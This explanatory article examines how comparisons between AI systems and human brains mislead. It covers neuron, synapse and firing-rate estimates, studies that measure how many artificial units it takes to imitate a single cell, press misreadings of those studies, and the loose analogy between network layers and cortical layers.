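# Misleading brain comparisons in public arguments about machine intelligence

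## What is being compared when people compare AI with a brain?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with the human brain. They compare the number of neurons in each, the brain's synapses with a program's parameters, or the power a brain uses with the power a data centre uses. Some take the result as a warning that machines will soon overtake people, others as proof that machines are nowhere near it. Such comparisons go back decades. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two well-known forecasters of AI, tried to work out when computer hardware would become "equivalent" to a brain. Shared vocabulary also encourages the comparison, since engineers borrowed "neuron" and "neural network" from biology for things that exist only as arithmetic. To judge these comparisons, readers need a few terms from each field and some idea of how certain the brain's numbers are.

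### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. Incoming signals raise or lower a small voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second.

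The axon branches at its far end and meets other cells at junctions called synapses. At a typical synapse, a small gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, calls each such arrival a "spike through synapse", and many estimates of the brain's computing power count these events. Synapses differ in strength, meaning how much they affect the receiving cell, and their strength changes with the history of activity on both sides. Much of what a brain learns is probably stored in those changes.

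That textbook outline leaves out that some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours and some release chemicals that drift across whole groups of cells. The brain's other cells, about as numerous as its neurons, may also play some part in processing. Knowing the parts is not enough to know what they do together. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

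### Units, parameters and operations

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a formula in a program. It multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products, adds one more number *b* (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

With inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the products are 1, −1 and 0.6. Adding a bias of 0.1 gives a total of 0.7. A common choice of *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the middle weight were −2, the total would be −0.3 and the output would be zero.

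The three weights and the bias are this unit's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Programmers arrange units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. A whole network can have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025). Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A computing course at the University of Washington gives about two tokens per word as a rule of thumb, though the ratio is often lower for plain English prose.

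During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with examples, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, and the parameters normally stay fixed while it runs. A brain's synapses keep changing while it works, so it has no separate training and inference phases.

Engineers measure computing work in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each one an addition, multiplication or similar step on two numbers. The small unit above needs three multiplications and three additions, so it uses six FLOPs before applying the function *f*. FLOP/s, with the slash, measures speed in operations per second. FLOPs and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, and so are the amounts of computation needed to train a network and to run it (inference). One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions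 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A graphics chip capable of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could in principle classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and train the network in a little over a day. Anyone who compares "the computing power of an AI" with a brain has to pick one of these numbers, and the choice can affect the result more than everything else in the comparison.

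### Where the brain's numbers come from

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. The researchers dissolved the tissue into a uniform suspension, counted cell nuclei in samples and scaled up. From the study's mean of 86.1 billion and standard deviation of 8.1 billion, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of about 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same technique and gave an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Neither sex nor age obviously explains the gap. The neuroscientist Roberto Lent, whose own group produced the lower count, nevertheless defended the familiar number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He answered the complaint about sample size by pointing to the difficulties of post-mortem work, but recommended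 caution in how people use such estimates. The disagreement hardly matters for comparisons with AI. Even the widest interval spans less than a factor of two, which makes the neuron count by far the most certain of the biological counts that people use.

Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and decay soon after death. *Scale of the Human Brain*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, starts from about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many if the number of synapses is proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. That gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, which is within the wider range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in most textbooks, though the count remains in dispute.

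Popular figures about the brain are furthest off on firing rates. Articles for general readers often say that neurons fire tens or even hundreds of times per second. Some neurons do reach such rates in bursts, but the average appears to be much lower. Electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones, which may be 90 per cent of the total, so recordings can overstate the average. Spikes also use energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. One estimate based on the energy budget of the cortex is 0.16 spikes per second, and by the same reasoning an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the brain as a whole, but acknowledges that the two lines of reasoning behind this range are fairly weak. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1.

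The brain's power consumption is less contentious. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, gives the usual figure of 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives about 12. Writers sometimes substitute the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, which is only about 16 billion, for the number in the whole brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews studies that found from 7 to 32 billion neurons in the cortex, with some people having twice as many as others.

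| Quantity | Common figure | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 86 billion | 61–99 billion | Cell counts in nine brains |
| Neurons, cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 7–32 billion | Three studies, large differences between people |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | Samples of cortex, scaled up |
| Average firing rate | Often 10 per second or more | 0.1–1 per second, perhaps 2 | Mostly energy budgets |
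| Power | 20 watts | 12–25 watts | Published estimates |

### Four checks

Four questions go a long way towards judging any comparison of this sort, whether the person making it wants to alarm or to reassure.

1. What is counted on each side?
2. What is the conversion assumption, and how uncertain is it?
3. Does the quantity track ability within brains and within machines?
4. Does the conclusion need equivalence, sufficiency or necessity?

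Many claims fail because they are unclear or inconsistent about what they count. "Neurons" may mean cells in one sentence and formulas in the next. A figure for "the brain" may cover only the cortex, and a figure for "an AI" may cover training it, answering one question, or serving millions of users at once.

Once both quantities are clear, comparing them requires a conversion rate, such as one parameter per synapse or one FLOP for each spike through a synapse. This rate is an assumption, and its uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the counts. Multiplying the table's range for synapses by its range for firing rates already gives results that span a factor of 100, before any assumption about the number of operations per spike. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns more bluntly that giving a nervous system a speed in FLOP/s at all may be "at worst a mismeasurement".

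A count can be precise and sensibly converted but still irrelevant if the quantity has little to do with ability. The elephant brain is the standard example. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had only about 6 billion, while the human cortex alone has 16 billion. The number of neurons may well matter, but the total is a poor guide to ability unless one also knows where the neurons are. Brain weight is no better a guide. Among the five women whose data Goriely reanalysed, all without cognitive impairment, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had about 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) about 63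 billion.

A machine's size and computing power do not determine its ability on their own. A neural network has as many parameters before training, when its output is noise, as it has afterwards. A chip performs the same number of operations per second whether it is running a capable model or a useless one. Among models that engineers build and train in similar ways, those with more parameters and computing power do tend to be more capable, which is why people use these measures. People go wrong when they apply that relationship to brains, which were not built or trained in that way.

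The last thing to check is whether the argument needs a claim of equivalence (a machine quantity equals the brain's), sufficiency (some amount is enough to match what the brain does) or necessity (nothing less will do). Carlsmith explains the difference by imagining that you want to build a brick bridge over a river and the only bridge you can study is an old one. If the old bridge is brick, you can count its bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but not that 100,000 is the minimum, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, you can't say how many bricks are "equivalent" to it until you explain what you want to know.

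"Equivalent" is also ambiguous when applied to brains. Carlsmith notes that it could mean the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, the power needed to do them in a brain-like way, or the power with which engineers could realistically find and train a system that does them. A fourth group of meanings relies on looser analogies with computers. There is no reason to expect the same number for all of these meanings.

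A forecaster who argues that computers will soon be powerful enough for human-level work needs to show only that computing power comparable to the brain's is sufficient, and to argue separately that someone will produce the software. A critic who argues that AI cannot reason because it lacks some feature of brains needs to show that the feature is necessary. Brain data rarely show this, since a single working example shows one way of doing a job. A possible exception comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who told Carlsmith that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, estimates of the brain's computing power would be evidence about the minimum required. Carlsmith did not investigate the idea, and it would need a good deal of support before a critic could rely on it.

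### "More powerful than the human brain"

In June 2025 Meta was setting up a lab to pursue "superintelligence". The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Is Creating a New AI Lab To Pursue 'Superintelligence'*, described the goal as "a hypothetical A.I. system that exceeds the powers of the human brain". A few days later, The New York Times' *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?* (2025) said the term was loosely defined but generally meant a machine "more powerful than the human brain". In both passages the newspaper used the comparison to explain the word and did not attribute it to Meta.

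In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025) pointed out that the newspaper report was about a company said to be preparing to unveil a lab for a system that did not exist. But Burnett mainly objected to the word "powerful". In physics, power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a typical large AI system on vastly more, so by that measure a kettle and any working AI are both already more powerful than a brain. Presumably nobody at the newspaper meant this. But if "powerful" means "smarter", Burnett argued, the phrase still has no clear content, because intelligence is hard to measure even among people. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell made a similar objection in Ars Technica's *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined "superintelligence"*, saying that intelligence "is not a single value"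 that allows direct comparisons.

The phrase "more powerful than" therefore fails the check on counting. It gives no quantity for either the AI or the brain, so there is no conversion to examine and no link with ability to test. It also assumes a common scale, which an equivalence claim would have to establish.

Burnett goes too far, however, in calling the claim impossible to clarify. Meta could easily replace it with a list of tasks and a standard of performance, and people could then test whether a machine met that standard. The Times explainer comes close to this with a related term, artificial general intelligence, which it describes as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. That description is vague and very broad, but it concerns performance, which people can test without settling how many watts or neurons it takes. Nor does the criticism bear on whether Meta could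 succeed, because an empty comparison is not evidence either way.

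## Is an artificial neuron a simplified brain cell?

Comparing neuron counts at least involves a specific quantity, unlike claiming that a machine is "more powerful than the human brain." But "neuron" refers to a living cell in a brain and a short calculation in an artificial network. They share a name because the calculation began as a theory of the cell. Whether they belong in the same count depends on how much of the cell the calculation still represents.

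### From a theory of nerves to a machine that would walk and talk

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, tried to show how a nervous system could carry out logic. They treated each neuron as a device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how this work accidentally laid the foundation for AI.

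A McCulloch-Pitts neuron counts its active inputs and fires if the count reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both are active, which is the logical operation AND. A threshold of one gives OR. McCulloch and Pitts also let a single inhibitory input prevent the neuron from firing, which gives NOT. A network with those three operations can evaluate any statement built from "and", "or" and "not". They stated their simplifying assumptions openly, including that the connections never change, which meant their neurons could not learn.

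Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who wrote a history of ideas about the brain, rejects the picture of neurons as binary switches. He argues that real neurons respond in a graded way, changing their activity as the stimulation changes. A single spike is all-or-none, as McCulloch and Pitts assumed, but how often and exactly when a cell fires can vary continuously.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, added learning in the late 1950s. His "perceptron" gave its inputs adjustable weights, and whenever the output was wrong, a simple rule raised or lowered the weights of the active inputs. In July 1958 the US Navy, which was paying for the work, demonstrated a version on an IBM computer. After about 50 attempts the program could tell left from right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself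 and be conscious of its existence". The same article compared the roughly 1,000 "association cells" planned for the first perceptron with the 10 billion neurons it gave for the human brain.

Nothing in the demonstration supported those expectations. Rosenblatt also predicted machines that would recognise people and translate speech, and networks descended from the perceptron now do both. But the evidence in 1958 was a program that could tell left from right, and calling its parts cells did not strengthen that evidence.

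### What the formula keeps and what it drops

The modern unit is close to Rosenblatt's, and the feature it shares with a real cell is the weighted summing of inputs. Engineers replaced the hard threshold with functions that respond more gradually, because their training methods depend on calculating how a small change in a weight would change the output.

An artificial neuron is a good model of the textbook neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the match on an "integrate-and-fire" neuron with 100 synapses. In this standard simplification, incoming pulses just add to a voltage that slowly leaks away. Given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, a single artificial unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

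Real brain cells do much more than the textbook neuron. An ordinary artificial neuron takes in a set of numbers and returns one number, with no representation of time. A brain cell is sensitive to timing, so two inputs may make it fire if they arrive a few milliseconds apart but not if they arrive further apart. People often treat an artificial neuron's output as a firing rate, which leaves out the timing of individual spikes.

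The unit also has no dendrites. In a real cell, an input's effect depends on where it arrives on the dendrites and which neighbouring inputs are active, because channels in the dendrites can amplify inputs that arrive close together. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin change how whole populations of cells respond, and ordinary units have no counterpart to them. In a 2023 atlas of the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted its cells into more than 3,000 groups, while a typical artificial network uses the same one or two formulas for all its units.

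An artificial unit is less constrained than most neurons in one respect. It can raise the activity of some of its targets and lower that of others, whereas most neurons either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them.

So the artificial neuron began as a simplified brain cell, and it is a fair model of a version of the cell that neuroscientists had already simplified a lot. It is harder to say how much the simplification loses.

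### How one cell came to equal 1,000 units

Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how much an artificial neuron leaves out by testing how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one brain cell. The cell was a simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Pyramidal neurons are a common type with one set of branches, called dendrites, at the base and another at the top. The simulation divided the dendrites into small compartments and calculated the currents through the ion channels in each.

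The team sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over this simulated cell's branches and recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes every millisecond. They then gave an artificial network the same input and trained it to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, however deep or wide. Temporal convolutional networks, which process a sliding window of recent input, did work, and the team kept increasing their size until the predictions were good enough.

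The network counted as good enough when its AUC reached about 0.991. AUC measures how often the network gives a higher spike probability to a millisecond that contains a spike than to one that doesn't. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) described this as 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy is the share of milliseconds predicted correctly. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so a useless program that always predicted silence would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

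In the preprint, the network that passed had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in total. The final paper, published in the journal *Neuron* in 2021, gave a range of five to eight layers. The depth can vary because wider layers can partly make up for having fewer of them. The claim that one real neuron is worth 1,000 artificial ones comes from the size of the successful networks, most of which had about 1,000 units.

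Most of the depth was due to one kind of synaptic receptor, NMDA. These receptors pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so an input has a larger effect if its neighbours on the branch are active too. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which gives inputs more time to interact. A single weighted sum can't capture these interactions. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell equally well.

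London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's number of layers and its complexity "is not obvious", and the magazine concluded from this that needing 1,000 units does not make a cell 1,000 times as complex. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out that the study compared one model with another. Nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs, and the real cell may well be more complicated than the simulated one.

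Retellings of the study dropped much of this caution. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* presented the study as evidence that imitating one neuron needs "a really, really powerful" network. A network of about 1,000 units was small even by 2021 standards.

### The same cell with far fewer parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound because their training might have missed a much smaller network. They released their data so that others could look for one, and *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents such a network.

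The ELM neuron model differs from the convolutional network mainly in having a memory. A convolutional network must recompute the cell's current state at every step from a long stretch of past input. The ELM neuron keeps a set of memory units, each fading at its own rate, much as a cell's voltage and chemical concentrations do. At every step, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory by combining the new input with what remains from earlier steps. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the probability of a spike.

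The ELM neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. It needed about 20 memory units and a hidden layer of about 40 ordinary units. A variant that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on the same branch needed only 8,000 parameters.

Both teams used the same simulated cell, data and pass mark. Only the imitator changed, and the cell's apparent complexity fell by a factor of about 200, or more than 1,000 for the variant. The ratio therefore depends as much on the imitator as on the cell. So does any estimate built on it, such as the figure of about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which assumes that every neuron needs the original network.

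Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, repeat the larger figure, that it can take 1,000 artificial neurons to simulate a real one, and suggest that this "likely accounts for" the failure to simulate the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans*. But at 1,000 units per cell, the worm would need only about 300,000 units. Even at 10 million parameters per cell, it would need about 3 billion parameters, which fit on a laptop. Researchers lack enough information about what the worm's cells and synapses do, and a bigger computer won't supply it.

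### Hard to imitate, but how useful?

Finding the smallest network that can imitate a neuron would not settle how much useful computing the neuron does. Predicting where every bubble will rise in a pan of boiling water would take an enormous network, even though the water does no useful computing. Some of the detail in a neuron's response may matter a great deal to the brain, and some may be a by-product of building cells out of membranes and proteins. A network that must reproduce every spike has to model both kinds of detail.

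Imitation can also be difficult in the other direction. The Effective Altruism Forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* suggests simulating artificial neurons with models of biological ones, and says there could be a similar overhead. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies two ten-digit numbers with a few thousand transistors, while a person needs a good part of the brain, a pencil and some time. If difficulty of imitation were the measure of power, the calculator would count as more powerful than the brain.

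It is more informative to give a neuron a task, such as the classic "exclusive or" (XOR) test, where the output should be on only if exactly one of two inputs is on. A single artificial unit, which turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold *T*, cannot do this. The output must be off when both inputs are off, so *T* must be above zero. Each input alone must switch the output on, so each weight must be at least *T*. The two weights then add up to at least 2*T*, so the output is on when both inputs are on, although it should be off.

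*What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a method for training a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell by adjusting the strengths and positions of its synapses. The trained simulation solved XOR and ten-bit parity (telling whether an odd number of ten inputs are on), and it classified images and sounds much better than a perceptron did. This is stronger evidence than the imitation studies provide that a single cell could do the work of a small network. That network may be very small, though, since a conventional network with ten hidden units can solve ten-bit parity. The result also does not show that real cells learn such tasks, because the training method relied on a deep network as a substitute for the cell.

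Segev has called on AI developers to replace their simple units with deep ones. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that it was an open question whether this would bring any advantage. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, have since tested the idea with networks of ELM neurons. With a fixed number of parameters, a designer can have many simple units or fewer complex ones. Networks at both extremes did worse than networks in between. When the parameter limit for one layer quadrupled, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

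Segev's proposal therefore has some support, at least for this kind of network. But making units more complex leaves fewer of them for the same budget, and past a certain point the added complexity isn't worth the loss. The tests involved adding spoken digits and predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, at scales far below those of commercial language models.

### Human cells against rat cells

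In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a study by several of the same researchers that used imitation to compare species. The preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, gives the design and the numbers. The team's Hugging Face page for its trained networks, *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists the same number of cells, network design and formula for the final paper.

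The team simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three of each species from each of four levels of the cortex. They took the shapes from real cells and the properties of the synapses from experiments. They adjusted the random input so that every cell fired about once a second, because differences in firing rate could otherwise have been mistaken for differences in complexity.

This time the size of the imitator stayed the same. Each cell got a network with three layers of 128 units, and the team measured how well it did. They turned the AUC into a "functional complexity index":

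FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

A cell scores 0 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is only 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, a difference far too large to be due to chance in the measurements.

By the formula, an index of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, and 0.22 to about 0.997. The network imitated both kinds of cell very well, but its shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for the human ones. A three-layer network already imitates the average human cell well enough to meet the 2021 paper's standard of 0.991. This is a problem for anyone who wants to multiply the two studies' results together, though the simulations differed too much for a strict comparison.

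The study is more persuasive about what makes one cell harder to imitate than another. Total dendrite surface area alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index. Human NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage in these models, accounted for much of the gap between the species. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the gap shrank but did not disappear. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, cites supporting anatomical measurements of 11.6 millimetres of dendrite in human cells from the upper cortex, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

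Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The index depends on which network is used as the benchmark, although the ranking of cells held when they tested some of the cells with two-layer and seven-layer networks. The simulated dendrites lacked voltage-sensitive sodium and calcium channels, which have unusual properties in humans. The team also leaves other species, including non-human primates, to future work. They did not measure intelligence, so the link from complicated cells to human thought remains a suggestion.

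### What the newspapers made of it

Steigman (2026) wrote in the university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence…*, that human neurons compute in more complex ways than those of "other mammals". The preprint compares them only with rat neurons, so cells from a macaque or a whale might score just as high. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) repeated the claim about "other mammals" the same day. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition…*, used both comparisons, with "rodents" in the summary and "other mammals" in the opening paragraph.

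Another misleading comparison appears in Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons*, which likens the study to John Henry's race against the steam drill, as if a cell and a network had competed at the same job. The study used the network as a measuring tool, and its only task was to predict the cell's behavior.

On 28 July a Chinese media account, Yangzheng Gongkaike (央证公开课, 2026), posted a video on the portal Sina under the headline *AI终于知道自己很难超人类了*, roughly "AI finally knows it can hardly surpass humans". The text says that one brain cell rivals a complex AI system and that the brain has nearly 100 billion such cells. It also says the researchers trained the AI on real data from biological neurons, but the training data came from simulations.

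The study measured how hard brain cells are to imitate and did not compare the abilities of people and machines. Its "AI system" was a network with 384 hidden units, which has little in common with the systems people worry about except the name, and no AI system "knew" or found out anything. The headline treats each cell as an AI system and multiplies, so that a brain becomes 100 billion AI systems, more than any company will ever build. To support a conclusion about ability, this argument would need evidence that matching human performance requires copying human cells.

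Xinhua's own Chinese article on the study, by Wang Zhuolun and Pang Xinyi (2026), also compared a single neuron with a deep network and also said "other mammals", but it concluded about AI only that more capable artificial units might be worth trying. In Israel, Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the science site Hayadan, warned in the opening summary that the finding does not prove that a single cell is the secret of intelligence. The summary added that the finding indicates the brain's building blocks are more sophisticated than people used to think, which the evidence supports.

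### Machines the size of a cat, an owl or a monkey

Because a unit and a cell differ this much, counts of them are poor guides to ability. OpenAI's published design for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, has 96 layers, each with 49,152 of the units that researchers usually call neurons, or about 4.7 million in all. That puts it between a honeybee, with about a million neurons, and a frog, with about 16 million. GPT-3 can write a paragraph, which neither animal can do, so its count is not a good reason to dismiss it.

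Some machines are closer to biology because their units send each other brief pulses, as nerve cells do. This restores some of the timing that ordinary units lack. The makers of these machines often advertise them by comparing them to the brains of particular animals.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Advertised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM simulation (2009) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | About 5,500 | Cat cortex |
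| Intel Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | About 110 | Owl brain, or capuchin monkey cortex |
| Darwin Monkey (2025) | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | Macaque brain |

IBM's team, led by Dharmendra Modha, ran its simulation on a supercomputer and said that the simulation exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. By neuron count this was modest, since a later study found only about 250 million neurons in a cat's cortex. The simulated tissue produced waves of activity when stimulated but did nothing else that a cat does.

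Henry Markram, who ran a rival brain-simulation project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called IBM's cat-brain claim a hoax. He objected that IBM's neurons were just points, without branches or most of the machinery of a real cell, and that the result was not even close to an ant's brain. He was right that comparing the simulation to a cat's brain greatly overstated what it did, even if IBM's own wording was about scale. But adding biological detail alone doesn't produce a working brain. A few months earlier, Markram had told a TED audience that building a human brain was possible within ten years, but ten years later nobody had built one.

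Intel was more careful with Hala Point, a research computer made of 1,152 specialised chips. The company gave the owl and capuchin figures as a rough guide to its capacity and said the machine was not for modelling brains. Zhejiang University in China compared the neuron count of its Darwin Monkey computer with that of a macaque. But a macaque's brain has about 6.4 billion neurons, and the machine has enough to match only the cortex, which has about 1.7 billion. Both computers also have far fewer connections per neuron than the thousands in a real brain.

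Even a perfect count of real neurons would not rank animals by ability. Elephants have more neurons than humans, but most of them are in the cerebellum, so people usually compare only the cortex. This works less well for whales. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale, a species of dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. Other researchers doubt the estimate because of how the team sampled the tissue. If the estimate is right, ranking minds by cortical neurons would place pilot whales above humans.

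## Are the layers of a neural network like the layers of the cortex?

Brains and neural networks also share the word "layer", and popular accounts sometimes treat this as a shared design. In 2013 *MIT Technology Review* listed deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, among the year's breakthrough technologies. The magazine wrote that the software "attempts to mimic the activity in layers of neurons in the neocortex". The neocortex has layers, but a network's layers don't correspond to them. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google project behind one of the best-known deep networks of the time, describes such networks more carefully online. His *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* calls them "loosely inspired by cortical (brain) computations". How loose the connection is depends on which layers are meant, because the word can refer to sheets of cells, stages of the visual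 system or steps in a program.

### Sheets, stages and steps

The human cortex is a few millimetres thick, and most of it has six layers of cells, which anatomists number from the surface inwards. The layers differ in the types of cell they contain and in where those cells send their axons. In the visual cortex, signals from the eyes arrive mainly in layer 4. Cells there pass them up to layers 2 and 3, which send much of their output to other parts of the cortex. Layer 5 sends signals to structures deeper in the brain, and layer 6 sends many back to the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex.

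A signal therefore doesn't enter at sheet 1 and leave at sheet 6 after six rounds of processing. One sheet also doesn't have to finish before another starts. In 2013, Christine Constantinople and Randy Bruno found that in rats the thalamus also drives the deep sheets directly, and that the deep sheets kept responding when the researchers silenced sheet 4. Many pyramidal cells in sheet 5 have dendrites that reach up to sheet 1, so a single cell can collect input from most of the cortex's thickness.

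A network's layers are more like the stages of the visual system than the six layers of the cortex. Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then through areas such as V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Each of these cortical areas has its own six layers. *Animal Detection in Natural Images* describes how cells in V1 respond best to simple features such as edges at a particular angle, while cells in the inferotemporal cortex, only a few synapses further on, respond to objects and faces.

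A network's layers are steps in a calculation, and in the simplest networks nothing flows back from a later step to an earlier one. In a network that recognises pictures, the early layers often detect edges and the later ones whole objects, much as the visual areas of the cortex do, and this similarity is partly deliberate.

### From cats to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. "Simple" cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while "complex" cells responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell might add up signals from thalamus cells whose sensitive spots lie in a row, and that a complex cell might combine signals from several simple cells that prefer the same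 angle.

Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan in 1980 and called it the neocognitron. The S-cells in each group detected the same small pattern at different positions. Each C-cell responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did, so a pattern could shift slightly without changing the result. He stacked three pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers and drew a diagram matching them to the visual system, ending in a "grandmother cell" that would respond to one particular object. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings supported the beginning of that sequence far better than the end.

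Convolutional networks, which Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, have the same basic structure. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position in the picture, multiplying each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adding the results. Suppose a three-by-three grid has weights of 1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right. On an evenly grey patch, the total is zero. On a patch with pixel values of 1 in the left column and 0 elsewhere, the total is 3. The layer therefore detects this kind of vertical edge wherever it occurs.

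A brain can't copy one set of weights to every position like this, because each cell in V1 has its own synapses. LeCun's network also learned by working backwards from its errors on labelled examples, and nobody has shown that the cortex learns this way. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012, told David Beyer in a 2015 interview that such networks resemble the way cells in the visual cortex respond to small regions. But he called the general resemblance between networks and brains "a faint analogy".

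The connection is even weaker for transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer layer compares each token with the others it has access to, takes a weighted average of information from them, and passes the result through a small network of ordinary units. The Google researchers who introduced the design in 2017 wanted a translation system that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training, and they did not model it on any brain area. They called the comparing and averaging "attention", a word from psychology, but the operation is arithmetic. Neuroscientists proposed only later that the hippocampus, which is important for memory, might do something similar.

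Transformers can also process pictures, which they cut into patches. *Echoes of the Prior* (Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger, 2026), a paper about an art installation, says these networks share "structural principles" with biological vision, but it calls the correspondences analogies, not equivalent mechanisms. That qualification matters because a standard vision transformer lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer, while a cell in V1 gets its main input from one small part of the scene.

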